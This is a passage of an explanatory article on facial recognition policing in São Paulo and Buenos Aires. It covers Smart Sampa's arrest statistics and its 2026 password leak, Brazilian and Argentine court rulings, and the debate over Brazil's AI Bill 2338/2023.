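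Officials say the missing data on race are the justice system's responsibility. But the guards take these people to a station where police identify them, and the city could have someone ask their race there. Amarilis Costa, who directs the lawyers' network Rede Liberdade, told AFP that without the data it is impossible to know whether the system suffers from "algorithmic racism". She is right, and for the same reason the city can't support its claim that there is no prejudice. Under the inter-American standards Alimonti relies on, the burden of proof could fall on the city.

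### Do more arrests mean less crime?

A digital counter outside the monitoring centre, called the "Prisômetro", shows the number of people jailed. The city calls it a transparency measure. A critic named Fernandes told Brasil de Fato that the counter amounts to political marketing and that arrests are a minor part of public security policy.

Arrests matter when the person is dangerous. In the second report's six months, police jailed 38 people wanted for homicide, 113 for robbery and 20 for rape of a minor or other vulnerable person. But the largest group, 595 of 1,198, is listed as "other". The city says in its notes that this category combines civil imprisonment over unpaid maintenance with traffic, firearms and other offences. According to a critical report that Costa co-wrote, nearly everyone in the category owed child support. She calls this "civil control". Parents who are owed that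 money might disagree, but jailing debtors is unlikely to reduce robbery.

The 6,850 arrests of people caught in the act are weak evidence that facial recognition itself is effective. An operator who sees a robbery on the screen can send a patrol car without identifying anyone, so ordinary cameras might have led to many of the same arrests.

Finding missing people is a real benefit, though most of those found aren't the abducted children often cited in debates about this technology. Smart Sampa located 102 missing people in the first year, at most 7 of them under 21. Of the 63 in the second report, 23 went back to their families. The other 40 went to a police station to close their cases, a procedure the city uses when someone is well and doesn't want to go home.

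The city's figures don't show whether Smart Sampa caused the 15% fall in robberies. Robbery might have fallen anyway because of ordinary policing, economic conditions or changes in how people report crime. A useful study would include checks that are missing from the city's figures. It would compare districts that got cameras early with similar districts that got them later, and check whether robbery moved a few streets away. To isolate the effect of facial recognition, it would also have to compare cameras that use it with cameras that don't.

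Smart Sampa costs about $2 million a month, according to AFP. That is roughly $10,000 for each fugitive jailed in the first year, ignoring everything else the cameras do. Whether this is good value depends on how many of those people the police would have caught anyway.

### The exposed passwords

On October 20, 2026, the news site UOL revealed that 181 Smart Sampa logins and passwords had been in a public online repository for about 11 months. The material also included personal data on more than 6,000 security officers and instructions for reproducing the platform's interface. *Conselho Nacional de Direitos Humanos pede suspensão do Smart Sampa* (Crobelatti, 2026) reports that outsiders could use this material to watch more than 58,000 cameras, including some in schools, crèches, hospitals and mental health centres. They could also look up people's names, taxpayer numbers and licence plates,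 and enter data into the system, though it isn't clear whether that included the watchlist.

Mayor Ricardo Nunes blamed the Smart Sampa data leak on a municipal guard who had joined the force in 2023. He denied any structural flaw and said there was no record of misuse (IstoÉ, *Nunes culpa GCM por vazamento de dados do Smart Sampa*, 2026). The city suspended the employee (Lima, *Prefeitura afasta funcionário após vazamento de dados do Smart Sampa*, 2026) and said it had strengthened security (Grandi, *Prefeitura de SP investiga vazamento de câmeras do Smart Sampa*, 2026).

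The mayor also said the city already knew about the exposed material and was monitoring it to catch intruders. If so, the city knowingly left passwords online that gave access to cameras in crèches and clinics. UOL's reporters said they had used the material to view images.

Critics had opposed Smart Sampa since 2023, when they challenged its tender in court. In February 2025, civil society groups used Rede Liberdade's *Nota de apoio ao Núcleo Especializado de Cidadania e Direitos Humanos* (2025) to back the state public defender's human rights unit over its statements on the programme. After the leak, the National Human Rights Council, a federal body with members from government and civil society, called for Smart Sampa's suspension.

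The council said that anyone with the passwords could have followed police officers home or watched journalists meet their sources. It also cited guessable passwords and the lack of two-step login, although the city's impact report had promised strong authentication. The council argued that the access logs can't show who was watching, because several people could share one login. This weakens the mayor's assurance that there was no record of misuse.

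The council asked state prosecutors to have the system suspended, preserve its records and seek compensation for collective harm. It also recommended a public civil action, a lawsuit that public bodies or associations can bring on the public's behalf. When the council's request became public on October 28, the city had not answered questions about it from the news agency Agência Brasil.

By then state prosecutors had said they would investigate, according to O Tempo's *MP vai investigar falha de segurança no Smart Sampa; entenda o caso* (2026), and someone had requested a city council inquiry. On November 3 the city opened its own investigation after UOL reported that a flaw had given access to images from 17,000 cameras for five days, according to Alves's *Prefeitura de SP abre investigação sobre vazamento de dados sigilosos* (2026). This flaw may or may not have been part of the same leak.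 On November 13, Jornal de Brasília's *Polícia de SP abre inquérito para investigar falhas no Smart Sampa* (2026) reported that São Paulo's police had since opened an inquiry.

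## Ban or regulate: the fights in courts and legislatures

In November 2022 the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get My Face Out of Your Sights") called on São Paulo to suspend the tender for Smart Sampa and hold public hearings. The campaign wants Brazil to ban facial recognition in public security, while others would let police use it under strict rules. Courts in São Paulo and Buenos Aires have ruled on whether a particular operator could explain and justify what it was doing, and have mostly avoided choosing between a ban and regulation.

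### Why the campaign wants a total ban

The campaign's main argument applies even if the software never makes an error. In its *Nota de repúdio à Plataforma de Videomonitoramento Smart Sampa*, Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira pointed out that the tender let the city file images of faces with the date, time and address, and combine them with records from health, education, traffic and police bodies. Officials could use these files to trace where someone had been. The tender also provided for tracking "suspicious" people, whom the system would classify by their movements, activities and characteristics such as colour.

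The campaign also argues that facial recognition puts more Black people in prison. It cites a police officer who told researchers that the people officers stop are always suspects of the "standard colour". Better software wouldn't correct bias in whom officers stop. Nunes told the Chamber of Deputies that studies from 2025 still found bias in the software despite technical progress.

A ban also has a practical advantage over regulation because it is easier to check whether police are complying, although they could still break it in secret. Rules only work if the police follow them after the cameras are running, when outsiders can see very little.

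### What supporters of regulation want

Police use these systems largely to look for people a judge has ordered them to arrest, and no officer can remember tens of thousands of faces. Some of the people Smart Sampa helped to jail were wanted for homicide or rape. Anyone who supports a ban has to accept that it would leave some people like them free for longer.

Supporters of regulation want to define in advance what police may use facial recognition for, have a person check every match, and bring in outside auditors. Caeiro (2022) argued for a version of this approach in *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America*, written for Chatham House, using Buenos Aires and São Paulo as examples. She recommended strong safeguards but also ruled out "indiscriminate" live facial recognition.

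This brings her closer to the campaign than the labels suggest, because a permanent network that scans everybody is arguably indiscriminate. She and the campaign would probably disagree about narrower uses, such as searching for one abducted child at one bus terminal.

### ViaQuatro: cameras that guessed passengers' moods

The first metro case began in 2018, when Idec, the consumer protection institute, brought a public civil action against ViaQuatro, the private company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro. ViaQuatro had put cameras in advertising displays, which it called interactive doors, at seven stations. The software estimated passengers' emotions, age and gender to help the company personalise advertising. Unlike the live facial recognition police use, it had no watchlist and didn't try to identify anyone.

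According to the judgment of São Paulo's state court, TJSP (2021), ViaQuatro argued in its defence that the doors only detected faces and sorted them into categories, stored no images and produced only statistics. Idec replied that the company was making passengers take part in market research without telling them. A court had earlier given ViaQuatro 48 hours to switch off the cameras or face a daily fine of R$50,000.

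On May 7, 2021, Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição ruled against ViaQuatro. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022), the central question was whether the company could use the technology without passengers' consent. Access Now's *Privacy win for 350,000 people in São Paulo* reports that the judge also found that ViaQuatro hadn't told passengers what the cameras did or given the court the information needed to prove that it used their images only for statistics.

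The judge called this an abusive business practice. She ordered the company not to capture images or other personal data without prior consent and to pay R$100,000 for collective harm. Idec had asked for at least R$100 million.

Both sides appealed. On May 10, 2023, the appeal court upheld the ruling and raised the award to R$500,000, which goes to a public fund, according to Idec (2023). ViaQuatro could still appeal at that point, but it isn't clear whether it did.

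The 2021 decision was narrower than a ban on facial recognition in the metro, although Access Now, a digital rights group that had given the court an expert opinion against the system, welcomed it as one. ViaQuatro could use the cameras again if passengers consented, and the case did not involve a police search.

The ruling may still matter for police cameras. Verónica Arroyo of Access Now read it as a precedent that software can count as processing biometric data even when it only estimates gender or emotion. On that reading, a police camera also processes the biometric data of passersby it doesn't match to anyone.

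### The state metro company: an operator that couldn't explain its plans

The second case was closer to policing. The state metro company, Metrô, had ordered a new surveillance system with facial recognition for some of its lines. In March 2022 the state and federal public defenders sued, together with Idec, Intervozes and the free expression group Article 19. Global Voices' *Brazilian facial recognition ruling can set an important precedent for country-wide use* reports that they sought at least R$42 million and hoped to influence the law well beyond the metro.

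On March 22 Judge Cynthia Thomé granted part of their request. Under the technical requirements quoted in her order, TJSP (2022), the system would store images of every passenger, accept outside data and be able to connect to other facial recognition systems. But she found nothing in the contract or the tender documents about the criteria, conditions or purposes for using facial recognition.

Metrô argued that most of the data processing would serve public security and so was exempt from the LGPD. Thomé replied that Metrô had formalised nothing and that use of the system on behalf of public bodies was "mere conjecture", which in itself suggested that the system was unsafe. At least at that early stage, an operator couldn't avoid the LGPD simply by mentioning public security.

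The judge weighed the risk to passengers' rights against the money Metrô had already spent and the losses it might suffer if installation stopped. She let the company keep installing the equipment but barred it from processing passengers' biometric data for facial recognition.

Metrô appealed and made a reasonable case for limited use. It said the system was mainly for managing crowds and for spotting people on the tracks, suicide attempts and abandoned objects. It would identify faces only in specific cases, such as when looking for a missing person, someone who had committed a crime in the metro or someone a judge wanted found. New footage would overwrite the old after 30 days.

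Metrô also said it would not keep a database of images of particular people. That is hard to reconcile with searching for a missing person, because the software needs a photograph to compare with passengers' faces. Perhaps Metrô meant to load a photograph for each search and then delete it.

On April 12 the appeal judge, Maria Laura Tavares, left the order in place for the time being. She reasoned that an order not to run the system did no immediate harm, because Metrô had said it wasn't running yet (TJSP, 2022). She didn't rule on whether Metrô's plans were lawful. Global Voices reported that the system had been in use since early 2020, but both judges treated it as not yet in operation.

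The latest known court record, from TJSP (2022), shows the case still before Thomé in late July that year, and no final judgment is known. Biometric Update's *Brazil deploys ISS facial recognition to secure Sao Paulo metro* reports that Metrô inaugurated the new system in December 2022 and planned to extend it to more lines. The launch may not have broken the order, which allowed installation and didn't cover functions such as tracking passenger flow. A later decision may also have lifted the order.

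### The Smart Sampa tender: who has to prove discrimination?

In 2023 a similar dispute over Smart Sampa ended differently. According to TJSP's order, Silvia Andrea Ferraro and others challenged the programme through an *ação popular*, a suit any citizen can bring against an unlawful public act. Judge Luis Manuel Fonseca Pires suspended the tender. He was concerned that the system might violate the LGPD and its use could threaten fundamental rights, above all by perpetuating structural racism, according to Agência Brasil's *São Paulo to have facial recognition cameras*.

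The city appealed. The appeal judge, Paola Lorena, lifted the suspension because she saw "no substantiated evidence" that video surveillance would worsen social and racial discrimination. The city then rescheduled the auction for May 26, 2023.

Lorena's standard is very hard for critics to meet. Nobody can measure how a system treats people before it exists, and São Paulo has since failed to record the race of most people released after a facial recognition error. The inter-American standards Alimonti relies on might have shifted the burden of proof to the city.

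Lorena had a point, though, because a judge who blocked every public contract that might cause harm would block a great many. The metro case differed largely in the burden of proof. Thomé expected the operator to explain its plans, while Lorena expected the critics to prove harm.

### Buenos Aires: the city had rules and broke them

When Buenos Aires launched its live facial recognition system in 2019, officials said they would use it only to find fugitives. From the start, a ministerial resolution strictly limited the system's use and required the city to destroy data once the court order behind it had lapsed, according to Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026).

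Abel (2026), in *Controles al reconocimiento facial*, describes how the system built its watchlist automatically, with nobody monitoring the process. It took identity numbers from the national database of fugitives, used them to fetch biometric data from the national registry of persons, and loaded the results into the search engine behind the city's cameras.

An error in the fugitives database could therefore put an innocent person's face on the watchlist. This helps explain why Guillermo Ibarrola spent about six days in custody in 2019. According to Pulitzer Center's *How We Investigated Mass Surveillance in Argentina* (2024), a different man with the same name had committed the robbery, in a city 600 kilometres away. Ibarrola's detention thus resulted from an error in the records rather than a false match.

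A few months after the launch, the city announced it had caught almost 1,700 wanted people. Pulitzer Center also reports at least 140 database errors that led to police checks or arrests. If both figures cover the same period, about one stop in 13 was a mistake, close to São Paulo's rate.

Officials switched the system off in 2020 because of the pandemic. That year two organisations, the Argentine Observatory of Information Rights (ODIA) and the Centre for Legal and Social Studies, went to court to have it stopped for good. Investigators appointed by the court then searched the security ministry's servers.

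According to Amnesty International, the city had retrieved biometric data from the national registry about ten million times, although the fugitives database held only around 40,000 people. It had also loaded 15,459 people who weren't in that database into the search engine. Frequent automatic updates might explain many of the retrievals, but not why the city loaded people who weren't on the list. The two journalists behind the Pulitzer Center investigation, Karen Naundorf and Sarah Pabst, found that the city had requested their data too and refused to tell them why.

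A judge suspended the system in 2022, and on September 7 that year a city court ruled its use unconstitutional. An appeal court confirmed the ruling in 2023. In EFF's collection of accounts by advocates responding to the 2024 report by Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara, ODIA president Tomás Pomar said the system's lack of transparency was a key reason for the order to disconnect it. Even after the ruling, the manufacturer refused to show the datasets and other parts of the system, and Pomar considered this use of trade secrecy central to the dispute.

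The city kept trying to restart the system. Abel reports that by October 2026 the suspension no longer applied, on condition that the system can be audited. The contractor also may not use footage from the city's cameras to train its own AI.

The type of audit was still undecided. In the simplest, a "black box" test, auditors look for bias by comparing the system's inputs with its outputs. In the most thorough, they take the system apart and test each module. A black-box test might show whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups, but it would miss the worst abuses found so far, which concerned whose data the city had requested. To catch those, auditors would have to examine the requests to the registry.

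The original contractor, Danaide, had said it couldn't disclose anything because it only held a licence for another company's software. The city now wants a more transparent supplier and has reportedly hired the US company Clearview AI. That is a strange choice, since Amnesty International says the company is known for exploiting biometric data on a massive scale without sufficient legal grounds.

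The city would also have judges request each addition to the watchlist. This is closer to the prior judicial control that Alimonti asks for, although the cameras would still scan everybody else.

This is a problem for supporters of regulation. Buenos Aires had written limits, and the scale of the breaches became known only because a judge had investigators inspect the servers. New rules would have to let someone outside the government inspect the system's records while it is running, as Alimonti proposes.

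### Elsewhere in the region

*Reconhecimento facial na América Latina*, by Venturini and Garay (2021), counted 38 state facial recognition initiatives in nine countries, including some that check the identity of people claiming benefits. More than 60% had no specific legal basis, and only three reported an audit, completed or planned. Some governments have since written rules. In the Argentine province of Mendoza, a decree allows the technology for arrest warrants, missing people and court-ordered checks on house arrest, according to Yori's *Este es el decreto que reglamenta el reconocimiento facial en las cámaras*. Bertolotti's *Reconocimiento facial* adds that two people must confirm each match and that the rules prohibit mass surveillance. The effect of that prohibition depends on whether scanning every passer-by counts as mass surveillance.

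### Bill 2338/2023: a ban with wide exceptions

Brazil's Congress could settle part of the dispute through Bill 2338/2023, the proposed general law on AI, which the Senate has passed. Article 13 classes real-time facial recognition in public places as an "excessive risk" and bans it, with exceptions for criminal investigations with a judge's approval, searches for missing people, people caught committing more serious crimes, and the execution of arrest warrants.

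In December 2025 the ban campaign and the Rights on the Net Coalition, a network of Brazilian civil society groups, objected that the exceptions cover every current use in policing and criminal prosecution. Their joint statement, Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), also says that none of the bill's oversight applies to these uses. The groups seem to be right about Smart Sampa, which the ban would barely affect because it mainly looks for missing people and people with warrants.

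The bill's rapporteur in the Chamber of Deputies, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, takes the opposite view. In late 2025 he called the Senate text "too restrictive" and proposed to loosen it, saying that restrictions would affect essential sectors such as public security. Since the text's exceptions are already wide, he may have been referring to their conditions, such as the need for a judge's approval in investigations.

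The coalition argues that comparing everyone's face with criminal databases treats the whole population as suspects. It also objects to the cost. Bahia has spent R$600 million on facial recognition since 2019, which O Panóptico estimates could have bought 1,500 ambulances.

The mistakes it lists include a system misidentifying a woman in Sergipe twice at the same event in 2024. It dates the arrest of the 80-year-old man in São Paulo to April 2025, but AFP put it in December. If April is right, he could be among the 59 people in the city's count of facial recognition errors.

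The campaign signed this statement even though the statement calls for controls and limits, not a total ban. The campaign may have decided that a ban was out of reach for now because the rapporteur wanted fewer restrictions. But the statement also describes the use of biometric technology for criminal prosecution and mass surveillance as manifestly unconstitutional, and it is unclear how limits alone would fix that. Alimonti's writings have a similar tension.

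The vote has been delayed repeatedly. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber, Hugo Motta, postponed it because deputies were still drafting their version and needed an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The bill began in the Senate, so any changes by deputies have to go back there.

In July Congress postponed the vote until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On October 1 the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). There was no sign of a vote by early December 2026.
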